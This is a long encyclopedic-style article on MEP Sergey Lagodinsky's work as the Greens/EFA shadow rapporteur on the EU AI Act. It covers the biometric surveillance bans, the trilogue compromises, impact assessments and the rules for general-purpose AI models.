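# Sergey Lagodinsky and the EU AI Act

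## Sergey Lagodinsky's role in the AI Act

Sergey Lagodinsky is a German lawyer and Green politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. He and Kim van Sparrentak from the Netherlands negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, for the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of Green and regionalist parties. Both were shadow rapporteurs, members who negotiate a draft law for a political group that does not lead Parliament's work on it.

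The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as most systems that read employees' emotions at work, and allows a larger class, high-risk AI systems, only under strict duties. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU safety law already requires an outside check, or if it serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants. A system on the list can be exempted if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament's *RECOMMENDATION on the draft Council decision* (2026) includes data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity among the duties for high-risk systems. Public authorities and bodies that provide public services must in certain cases also carry out a fundamental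 rights impact assessment before they first use such a system. Chatbots and deepfakes are mostly subject only to transparency duties, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or looking at a generated image. The Act adds no duties for spam filters and most other everyday software. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, have separate rules because nobody can know in advance what each customer will use them for.

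### Before the AI Act

Lagodinsky holds a law degree from Göttingen and a master's in public administration from Harvard, according to *Dr. Sergey Lagodinsky*, a Global Data Innovation speaker profile. He wrote his doctorate at the Humboldt University of Berlin on human rights, anti-discrimination law and freedom of speech. He practised law in Berlin, then headed the department for the EU and North America at the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens.

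Parltrack's *Sergey LAGODINSKY*, an entry in a database of Parliament's own records, lists him as vice-chair of the legal affairs committee (JURI) from July 2019 to July 2024. He was a substitute on the civil liberties committee (LIBE), where he later negotiated the AI Act. Substitutes can still speak and negotiate files, and they can vote when a full member of their group is absent.

Lagodinsky began working on AI before there was a draft law. Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, but it can adopt reports that ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. He was the Greens' shadow rapporteur on three such JURI reports, covering the ethics of AI, civil liability for harm that AI causes, and the use of AI under international law, including by armed forces. On 1 October 2020, the day described in Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), JURI adopted the ethics and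 liability reports and one on intellectual property. Parltrack lists 219 amendments in Lagodinsky's name on ethics, 110 on liability and 25 on international law. He was also a substitute member of Parliament's special committee on AI from September 2020 to March 2022.

Shadow rapporteurs have little choice about whom they work with. On the third of those reports, the lead author was Gilles Lebreton of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, as Parltrack records, and Lagodinsky's counterparts included Karen Melchior of the liberal Renew group. Lagodinsky and Melchior both spoke when JURI debated the draft AI Act on 26 January 2022. The minutes list two other speakers, the Social Democrat Ibán García del Blanco and the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss (European Parliament, 2022). Voss was writing JURI's opinion on the law, meaning the amendments that one committee recommends to the committees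 in charge.

### How a shadow rapporteur gains influence

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each had to settle a position before negotiating a common text. In Parliament, LIBE and the internal market committee (IMCO) shared the file. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was lead rapporteur for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from Renew, was lead rapporteur for LIBE. They wrote the draft report, the first version of Parliament's changes, and the other members began by responding to it.

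A shadow rapporteur's first tool is the amendment. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported that members tabled some 3,000 amendments, which the two committees debated on 30 June 2022. Parltrack attributes 601 amendments on the AI Act to Lagodinsky, by far his most on any file and more than a fifth of the 2,761 in his name by August 2024. Members of a group sign amendments together, so the total is not a measure of his personal effort. Across all files, he shares 452 amendments with van Sparrentak and 473 with the German Green Alexandra Geese. The total does show that the Greens came with a full set of alternative wordings and had something to trade in most parts of the law.

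The groups bargain over compromise amendments. No committee can sensibly vote on 3,000 separate proposals, many of which contradict each other, so the lead rapporteurs merge them, article by article, in closed meetings with the shadows. A shadow might give up one demand to get a phrase into another article, or offer the group's support for a whole package in return for a single safeguard. If the committee adopts the compromise, the rival amendments on the same passage normally fall without a vote. A smaller group probably gets most of its influence in these negotiations, which also leave the fewest public traces of any stage. One trace is the European Parliament (2022) record of a joint committee meeting on 26 October 2022, where both Green shadows, van Sparrentak for IMCO and Lagodinsky for LIBE, spoke on the item about the compromise amendments. The minutes list the speakers in order but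 don't record what they argued.

A shadow rapporteur's offer matters only if the group then votes as promised. Shadow rapporteurs advise their colleagues how to vote on each item, and most colleagues, who have not read the file, follow the advice. The two committees approved the compromise text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

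The Greens held about 70 of Parliament's 705 seats, and the text would have passed easily in June 2023 even if all of them had voted against it. Their threat to vote no was therefore weak at the end of the process. It mattered more earlier, when the lead rapporteurs wanted the support of as many groups as possible before negotiating with the Council, and on individual points that split the larger groups, above all facial recognition.

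After the June vote, Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the text of the law in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament's rules give the shadow rapporteurs of every group that wants to take part a place on its negotiating team. They see the drafts and offers, and can warn the lead rapporteurs that a concession will lose votes. But the lead rapporteurs speak for Parliament and decide, with the team, when to settle. The negotiators reached a political deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Police use of AI and the rules for foundation models (Parliament's earlier term for roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models) were among the last points open.

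Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Greens/EFA group backed the law, as it had Parliament's position nine months earlier. The Official Journal published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, though most of its duties were to apply later.

A shadow rapporteur does not write the draft report, cannot call a trilogue, has no veto and cannot commit Parliament to anything. Benifei and Tudorache could write the draft and had a large say in the timing of the rest, though they too needed a majority. It is therefore rarely possible to prove that a clause is in the AI Act because of a particular shadow rapporteur. In the Greens/EFA statement on the final vote, for example, Lagodinsky credited the group's efforts with several bans and said the group had "managed to substantially improve" the Commission's proposal,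 naming the fundamental rights impact assessment among other things. The assessment was missing from the 2021 proposal, but Agence Europe's account of the June 2022 debate shows that members of the committees were already pressing for impact assessments, and the Greens could not have put one into the law by themselves. The evidence supports little more than the claim that they helped to win it.

### The division of labour with Kim van Sparrentak

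Lagodinsky was the Greens' shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee (LIBE), and van Sparrentak was their shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee (IMCO). Formally, Lagodinsky covered policing, migration and data protection, while van Sparrentak covered the rules for products and companies. But both had a stake in every article because the two committees worked on one text and voted on it jointly. *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a short profile by the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, where he once worked, describes the two as negotiating the Act together for the group.

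Their comments on the final vote follow the committee lines fairly closely. Lagodinsky spoke about the bans on emotion surveillance and some kinds of predictive policing, AI in migration control, and protections against facial recognition, which he thought "could have been more robust". Van Sparrentak spoke about lobbying by large technology companies and about the biggest AI models, whose makers would have to test them and disclose more about their training data and energy use. She also mentioned the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

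The two shadow rapporteurs' areas overlapped. Discrimination by a public authority is as much a civil liberties matter as a market one, and Lagodinsky claimed the new environmental obligations as a gain. The arrangement makes it hard to tell what Lagodinsky himself thought, because a Greens position on the AI Act may come from either shadow rapporteur, from both, or from the wider group. Only a signed or quoted statement settles which.

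### Posts since 2024

After the European elections of June 2024, Lagodinsky moved away from the committee where he had negotiated the Act, and the Greens/EFA members elected him as one of the group's vice-presidents (also called vice-chairs). Sources give different starting dates. Agence Europe's *Greens/EFA group elect Vice-Presidents and Treasurer* (2024) dates the election to 25 June 2024, and the Greens/EFA notice names the same people. Parltrack lists him in the group's leadership only from 16 July, the day the new Parliament first met. Both can be right, since the first is the date of the election and the second is the start of the term. Greens/EFA's *Sergey Lagodinsky* (2022) already gives him the title, but Parltrack lists him as an ordinary member of the group until 15 July 2024, so the page was most likely updated automatically with the later title.

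Lagodinsky stayed in JURI, left LIBE, and became a full member of the foreign affairs committee and a substitute member of the industry committee. Greens/EFA's *Sergey Lagodinsky* (2025) shows that he is the group's coordinator in JURI, which means he organises its members there and helps decide who gets which file. According to Global Data Innovation, he is responsible for foreign affairs and digital policy as vice-president.

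JURI also brought Lagodinsky back to work on the AI Act. In autumn 2024 Parliament set up a working group to monitor how the Commission and the member states implemented the law. Kroet (2024) reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* that the co-chairs were Benifei for IMCO and McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, for LIBE. JURI had asked to join but had not yet chosen a representative. It later picked Lagodinsky, whom The Parliament Magazine's *Sergey Lagodinsky* introduces as the committee's representative in the group. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament’s AI working group* that another Green, the Czech member Markéta Gregorová, had also joined.

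Members of this group can question officials, but they cannot amend the law or order anyone to enforce it. Kroet expected most of the group's discussions to be private. The group was still meeting in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor spoke to it about his office's task of supervising AI systems that the EU institutions use (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*).

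In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a law that would amend the Act and delay its high-risk duties. Lagodinsky was no longer one of the group's shadow rapporteurs. That work went to Gregorová in LIBE and again to van Sparrentak in IMCO, according to Stieffatre in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. Lagodinsky instead became rapporteur for JURI's opinion on the omnibus, which is listed on the European Parliament's *Sergey LAGODINSKY* page and appears to be the only JURI opinion on AI that he has led. He was appointed on 3 December 2025, and the committee voted 18 to 6 in favour on 24 February 2026, according to the European Parliament record. This time he was responsible for the first draft, but the adopted text is the committee's. Its members could add amendments that he had not written, and IMCO and LIBE were free to ignore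 the opinion.

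## Bans on biometric surveillance and other uses of AI

Much of what Lagodinsky argued in public about the AI Act concerned Article 5, which lists the banned uses of AI. The most heated disputes over the article were about software that identifies people by their physical features or predicts what they will do, especially when police use it.

Remote biometric identification means matching people's faces or other bodily traits against a database, at a distance and without their active involvement. It is live ("real-time" in the Act) if the match comes at once or after a short delay, and after-the-fact ("post") if someone runs the comparison later on recordings. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups, for example by ethnicity, based on their faces or bodies, without trying to identify them. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions from the same kind of data, as a video lie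 detector does. Predictive policing here means estimating how likely a person is to commit a crime.

### What each version of the law banned

| Use of AI | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Ban for police, with exceptions for crime victims, imminent threats and suspects in 32 kinds of crime | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for police, with similar exceptions but only 16 kinds of crime |
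| Identification from recordings | No ban; high-risk | Ban, except for police searches over a serious crime with a judge's prior approval | No ban; high-risk, with extra limits on police |
| Biometric categorisation | No ban; duty to inform people | Ban for sensitive or protected traits, including gender | Ban for race, politics, union membership, religion or belief, sex life and sexual orientation, with a carve-out for police |
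| Emotion recognition | No ban; duty to inform people, and high-risk for police and border guards | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | No ban; high-risk | Ban on predictions from profiling, personality traits or past offences | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |

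Parliament also added a ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and it stayed in the final law. Companies such as Clearview AI and PimEyes work this way, and European data protection authorities already considered the practice unlawful, according to the research service of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag (2025).

On the day of the June 2023 vote, Lagodinsky said Parliament wanted to ban biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing, and the recognition of emotions, gender or sexual orientation. "All of these bans were not part of the Commission proposal," he added in Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), calling them a big win for the group.

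For emotions, gender, sexual orientation and predictive policing, he was right. For biometric surveillance he was not, at least as most readers will understand the sentence. The Commission had already proposed to ban live identification by police, with exceptions. Benifei, IMCO's lead rapporteur, had earlier complained about the loopholes in that ban: it left out private spaces and recordings, and it made exceptions for some criminal investigations, he said at an event described in Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. Parliament removed the exceptions, extended the live ban to private operators such as shops, and added strict limits on searching recordings. That was a large change, and Lagodinsky could have claimed a share in it without overstating. (He may have meant that *not all* of the bans were in the proposal, which would be true.)

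### Lagodinsky's case for the bans

Lagodinsky's own reasoning is easier to find in his speeches and statements than in amendments he signed with others. It has roughly four premises, which do not all support the same bans.

Before Parliament had fixed its position, Lagodinsky appeared with Benifei at an event moderated by Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens/EFA group. Lagodinsky argued that no space or civil society under surveillance is free. By this reasoning, better technology would not help, because someone who expects to be recognised may stay away from a demonstration even if the software never makes a mistake. Lagodinsky gave no figures for how many people would stay away.

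His second premise is that some of these systems cannot do what their makers promise. In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, he mocked software that supposedly detects whether Manfred Weber, leader of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group, is happy or annoyed, or reads the sexual orientation of everyone in the chamber from their faces (transcript in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle*, 2023). This is a good argument for banning emotion recognition everywhere, since a lie detector that fails in a school will presumably fail at a border. It is a much weaker argument for banning facial recognition, which does find people despite its errors.

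The third premise is that Russia and China already use such tools, to the detriment of civil liberties. This shows only what governments do when courts and voters cannot stop them, so the argument also depends on the claim that EU governments might misuse the tools. Two of Lagodinsky's allies raised this possibility. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who was Renew's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, pointed out at the earlier event that some EU governments were already working against democratic principles. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate in the Greens/EFA group, asked members in the June debate to imagine the worst politician in their country controlling the cameras.

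Lagodinsky also argued that the bans have few drawbacks, because most applications of AI fall outside the law's restrictions. He called this approach "technology realism", as opposed to technological optimism or pessimism.

The main objection came from the EPP. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, argued in the same debate that Parliament should also think about how AI could protect people. He said that among abducted children who do not survive, 76 per cent die within three hours. The EPP therefore wanted to let police use live identification in narrow cases: to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and pursue serious criminals.

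Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters, but he offered no evidence that live facial recognition finds children in time. Benifei said in the same debate that the cameras had no proven benefit for security and were less accurate for some groups, including children. Even a "targeted" search for one child requires the software to check every face that passes. Lenaers could reply that briefly scanning strangers is justified if it could save a life, and in a single case many people would agree with him. The bans make more sense as a judgement about what happens once the cameras and databases are in place.

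Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions (Biometric Update, *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*). But it voted down, by 306 to 277 with 38 abstentions, a ban on automated behavioural surveillance, meaning software that flags unusual conduct in public (Patrick Breyer, 2023). Lagodinsky later regretted that the law had no comprehensive ban on "behavioural observation by AI", which Parliament itself had refused.

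### The December 2023 trilogue

National governments wanted far more freedom for police. In *The Member States’ Wish List*, Henning published a text that the Council presented during the final talks. The text allowed police to sort people by race, religion or politics if the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. It banned emotion recognition only in workplaces and education. Its only limit on predictive policing was that police could not investigate someone solely because of a prediction. It left searches of recordings legal, with a duty to notify the authorities, and allowed live identification of suspects in 19 kinds of crime. The Council also wanted to remove border-control software that checks travel documents from the high-risk list.

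The negotiators settled the rules for foundation models first, at least in principle, and then got stuck on policing. Eunews (2023) reported that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position on police. Parliament's side was also divided. Henning, citing Euractiv, wrote that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats, seemed to support the Council's demands at least for a time. García Pérez's party governed Spain, which was chairing the Council. Benifei opposed the demands. This left Lagodinsky badly placed, because he was Tudorache's counterpart in LIBE, while Benifei, who could resist the Council's demands, was the rapporteur for the other committee. Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy* says the Greens' negotiators pushed for a complete ban on live identification throughout the talks, but no public record shows what Lagodinsky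 argued in them.

Parliament gave up the complete ban on live identification, the ban on most searches of recordings, and the bans on emotion recognition by police and border guards. In migration control, the law classified uses such as assessing asylum applications as high-risk instead of banning them, which Lagodinsky counted as a safeguard. Cornelia Ernst of The Left saw the missing bans as one of the law's main failures. Governments also got a delay for the EU's large migration and police databases, where AI components already in use would not have to comply until the end of 2030.

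A comparison of the Council's text with the Act shows what Parliament got in return:

- The list of crimes that justify a live search for a suspect shrank from 19 to 16, losing computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.
- Police who start a live search in an emergency must request authorisation within 24 hours, where the Council wanted 48, and can no longer postpone the fundamental rights impact assessment.
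- The ban on predictive policing covers the prediction itself, even if no investigation follows.
- Searches of recordings for a known suspect need authorisation, where the Council had offered only notification.

Not every change favoured Parliament. The Council's text required a judge to authorise live searches, while the Act also allows an independent administrative authority to do so. The Act drops the exception for sorting people by traits linked to a crime, but it still exempts the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", and the scope of that phrase is unclear. Governments may also have put some demands into their text so they could trade them away, so the list probably overstates Parliament's gains slightly.

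The first reports of the deal said that police could search recordings only for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. That limit, one of the deal's gains, disappeared while officials wrote the detailed text. Patrick Breyer complained about the change in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, and the Greens/EFA account confirms it.

France led a push for a broad military and defence exemption that would also cover private contractors, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. Article 5 therefore does not apply to an intelligence service that scans faces only for national security.

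### Facial recognition at a railway station

Suppose police are looking for a man they suspect of human trafficking. Cameras at a large station compare every passing face with his photograph. They miss him, and a week later officers search the recordings.

Parliament's June 2023 text would have banned the live search, even with a judge's approval. It would have allowed the later search if a judge had approved it beforehand, because trafficking is one of the serious crimes for which Parliament allowed such searches.

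The AI Act allows police to run a live biometric search for a trafficking suspect only if the country has passed a law permitting it. Trafficking is one of the 16 crimes listed in the Act for such searches, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They then need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, with limits on time, place and the person sought. Police systems are registered in a section of the database that the public cannot see, although the Greens/EFA account describes the database as public.

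These conditions restrict whom the police may look for but do little to protect the other people in the station. If 100,000 people pass through in a day and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will produce ten false alarms, whether or not the suspect is there. The Act forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, but an officer may still stop and question all ten people.

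The police need authorisation to search recordings, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect, for instance to put a name to a face filmed during the crime. The AI omnibus has delayed these rules along with other high-risk duties.

Parliament's text and the AI Act differ most on minor crimes. If police wanted a man only for spraying graffiti on a train, both texts would forbid a live biometric search for him. Parliament's text would also have forbidden searching recordings for him, but the AI Act allows this for any criminal offence.

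Parliament would have banned a private company that owns a station from scanning faces live to spot known shoplifters. Article 5 as adopted bans live identification only when it is used for law enforcement, so the company would instead be subject to data protection law and the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

In both June 2023 and March 2024, Lagodinsky counted the fundamental rights impact assessment among the main gains. Before an organisation first uses a high-risk system, it must describe what it will use the system for, how long and how often, which groups the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

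The final duty to make an assessment is much narrower than the one Parliament wanted. In June 2023 Benifei told members that Parliament's version would apply to companies and public authorities that use high-risk AI. The Act limits the duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set the price of life and health insurance. A welfare office that scores applicants and a bank that scores borrowers must both make an assessment. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants does not have to, although that system is also high-risk. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, are exempt.

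Parliament's text also required larger organisations to involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment, and forbade any organisation to use a system if it could not produce a plan to reduce the risks. The Act contains neither rule, and the authority that receives the results does not have to approve them before the organisation starts using the system. Public bodies must still write down risks they might otherwise ignore, and regulators can examine this record after a complaint. In March 2024, Lagodinsky accurately described the assessment as being "for certain AI deployers".

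### The charge that the law legitimises facial recognition

Digital rights groups attacked the compromise as soon as the negotiators announced it. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the file, had called the rule on remote identification a full ban with only three exceptions. Access Now's *What’s not in the EU AI Act deal* replied that the rule was "a guidebook on how to use" the technology. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* objected that the EU was setting conditions for such systems for the first time when it should have banned most of them.

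Patrick Breyer, a member of Lagodinsky's own group, also accused Parliament in *Pirates* of setting out to ban biometric mass surveillance and "ending up legitimising it". He and Kolaja voted against the law on 13 March 2024. The roll call of the European Parliament (2024) shows that four other Greens/EFA members did too, including Gregorová, who later negotiated the AI omnibus for the group. Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak were among the group's 58 members who voted in favour. Hahn, who had negotiated for the liberals, abstained.

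Lagodinsky had answered the critics the day before. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), he conceded that the law was "weaker" than Parliament had wished and that he would have loved a complete ban on biometric facial recognition. But he called the law "better, much better, than no regulation at all" and pointed to the ban on emotion recognition for students and employees, the impact assessment and the rules for foundation models. His written statement the next day repeated the concession about facial recognition.

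Lagodinsky was comparing the law with having no AI Act, and on that comparison he is right about the law itself. Article 5 sets minimum conditions for countries that want to let police scan faces, but it does not itself authorise any force to do so. Countries can set stricter conditions or refuse to allow it. Breyer was comparing the law with the ban that Parliament had adopted nine months earlier, and by that standard it was plainly a defeat.

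Lagodinsky overstated the ban when he told Parliament that "indiscriminate mass surveillance is no more possible". Police can no longer scan crowds live just to see who is there, but every permitted search still scans everyone who passes the cameras. Breyer noted that over 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed crimes, and concluded that governments could use these warrants to justify permanent scanning anywhere. He also overstated the risk, because each authorisation must be necessary for a particular search and limited in time and place. But the Act does not cap the number of authorisations, so a busy station could be under surveillance for much of the year.

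The political half of Breyer's charge is harder to test. In their account, the Greens/EFA acknowledge that some people feared the conditions would serve as an "instruction manual" and make it harder to oppose facial recognition in principle. In summer 2025, police used live identification around Frankfurt's main station, which opponents called a "Dammbruch" (the breaking of a dam) in a paper submitted to the Bundestag. The timing fits Breyer's prediction, but German police had wanted the technology long before the AI Act, and the Frankfurt case alone cannot show that the law encouraged them. Opponents also use the Act to support their case. In another Bundestag paper, they cite the freedom it leaves countries to set stricter rules, and call on Germany to rule out both live identification in public spaces and searches of recordings.

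## Rules for general-purpose AI models

Rules tied to a particular use are poorly suited to a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which can summarise a contract, write software or sort job applications. In 2023 the negotiators had to decide whether the law should bind the maker of such a model or only the companies and authorities that use it in risky ways.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how national governments then moved step by step towards regulating them. A Slovenian draft regulated general-purpose AI only if someone sold or used it for a purpose that the Act covered. A French draft gave makers some duties if their AI might end up in a high-risk system, and a Czech draft gave them all the duties that applied to high-risk systems. In November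 2023 the EU's three largest countries abruptly moved away from such regulation.

### Three answers

Parliament's position of June 2023 covered every foundation model, whatever its size. Makers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They also had to check their training data for problems such as bias, limit the model's energy use and write documentation for the companies that would build on it. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, they had to register the model in an EU database and, if it generated content such as text or images, publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. Parliament did not classify the models as high-risk. Hahn, the liberal negotiator, told the chamber that members had chosen quality standards instead.

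In October 2023 Parliament's negotiators gave up the idea of identical duties for all models and accepted a plan with heavier duties for the most powerful ones. On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's technical experts, Germany, France and Italy led the opposition to any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

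The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was the model card, a document that each developer would have to make available, describing the model's capabilities and limits and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. Governments could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the code's transparency rules without correcting the breaches, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment. The three governments also rejected the two-tier plan.

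The AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Makers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning roughly that its unusual capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale.

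Makers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against attackers, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication).

### Two models under the three texts

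Suppose one company trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold, and another trains one with 3×10²⁵, three times the threshold.

| Text | Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Risk reduction, data checks, energy limits, documentation, registration | The same |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Model card and code of conduct, with no penalties at first | The same |
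| AI Act, 2024 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

Parliament's text and the three governments' paper treat the two models alike. Parliament did so because it wanted binding rules for every developer, while the governments wanted to avoid strict rules for any of them.

Under the AI Act, the maker of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power, but the Commission decides. The maker of the smaller model has only the basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as a very large number of business users. The Act requires less of the smaller model's maker than Parliament had wanted, since nobody has to look for risks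 to fundamental rights before releasing it.

At a briefing in January 2024, the law professor Philipp Hacker described these as minimum rules but thought them better than none (transcript in Science Media Center 2024). The three governments nevertheless lost the main argument. The Act allows fines for breaches in both tiers, whereas even the Commission's compromise draft of 19 November 2023, which kept the tiers, had mentioned no penalties.

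### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

The argument against regulating model makers starts from the design of the AI Act, which regulates uses of AI. Schwartmann (2023) set out this view in a December 2023 lecture, comparing a model's maker to the maker of a hammer, who is not responsible if someone commits murder with it. On this view, nobody can train a foundation model so well that it never helps someone break the law. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, added that makers cannot foresee everything their customers will build and that a model's size is no measure of its risk.

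Bitkom's objection to judging models by size is partly right. The threshold is based on the computing power used in training, and a carefully trained model below it may well be more dangerous than a poorly trained one above it. But a maker knows that figure before release, when nobody can know how much harm the model will do. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and makers can contest the presumption, which corrects some of the threshold's errors.

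The hammer comparison is weaker. A hammer's manufacturer is responsible if the head flies off, and some of a model's faults are similar. Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on a model that rates women's applications lower than men's. The company can test its tool, add filters and train the model further on its own examples. It usually cannot inspect the original training data or find out why the fault arose, and every other customer has to discover the fault for itself. Downstream firms can make some repairs, but the maker can often do it better, and only has to do it once. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) accordingly objected that the three governments would shift costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies.

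The other argument was about European industry. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France feared that binding rules would hold them back just as they were catching up with American rivals. Aleph Alpha had recently secured a $500 million funding commitment, Kohn and van Neerven note, but its competitors were far larger and could spread compliance costs over many more customers. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the German and French industry federations also opposed the two tiers.

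This is a reasonable objection to Parliament's June text, under which a start-up would have had the same duties as Google. It seems weaker against the tiers, since the heavier duties would have fallen mainly on companies from outside Europe. Perhaps the governments expected their own companies to cross the threshold soon. European businesses also disagreed with each other. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, wanted the law to cover foundation models, according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). Many smaller firms buy models rather than make them.

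Verfassungsblog objected that the self-regulation proposed in the joint paper included no outside check and no sanctions. That is slightly unfair, because the paper allowed for a body that could check model cards and for penalties later on. Hacker made a better objection at an earlier briefing, in December 2023, when he said that companies can leave a voluntary code, as Twitter had done (Science Media Center (2023)). The three governments called their code mandatory, but a company that ignored it would at first have risked only bad publicity.

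### Lagodinsky and the German government

The Greens/EFA group clearly wanted binding rules in 2023, but Lagodinsky's own view is harder to establish. In the debate of 13 June, van Sparrentak, his counterpart in IMCO, spoke for the group and welcomed legal limits "instead of self-regulation for large models like ChatGPT" (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023, translated from the Dutch). In the group's statement on the vote the next day, she discussed ChatGPT again and called for "strict and binding rules". Lagodinsky spoke on both occasions, but about the bans, fundamental rights and the balance of the law as a whole. He did tell the EPP to respect the compromise, which included duties for foundation models.

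The November paper put Lagodinsky in an awkward position because a German government that included his own party was trying to remove rules he had helped to negotiate. The Greens were then governing with the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, was a Green. Hahn, a member of the FDP, had the same problem.

No public statement by Lagodinsky on the paper can be found. Table.Media reported that the shadow rapporteurs cancelled a meeting planned for 20 November and that the governments' proposal met with rejection in Parliament. Lagodinsky was one of the shadow rapporteurs, but nothing shows what he told the others or the Green ministers in Berlin. His silence does not mean that he agreed with the government, and other German Greens were openly sceptical of lighter rules. In October, before the paper appeared, Tabea Rößner called demands for deregulation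 "anachronistic" in a debate summarised in the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung*.

Lagodinsky praised the rules for foundation models in his March 2024 plenary speech. Germany had accepted the final text by then, so praising the rules no longer meant contradicting his party's ministers.

### The code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice that explains how makers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but makers that do not sign must prove in some other way that they comply, according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. Makers can be penalised for breaking the Act itself, whereas the three governments had proposed a compulsory code without penalties.

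Whoever writes such a code has much influence over what the law means in practice. In July 2024 Benifei and other members complained that the Commission planned to start drafting with model makers alone, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). Thirteen independent experts eventually wrote the code, with comments from more than 1,000 organisations and individuals.

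The third draft, from March 2025, caused the sharpest dispute. Meyer (2025) traced the changes between drafts in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks that companies must assess. The second no longer named disinformation but kept large-scale manipulation, such as election interference. The third moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list that companies could choose to consider.

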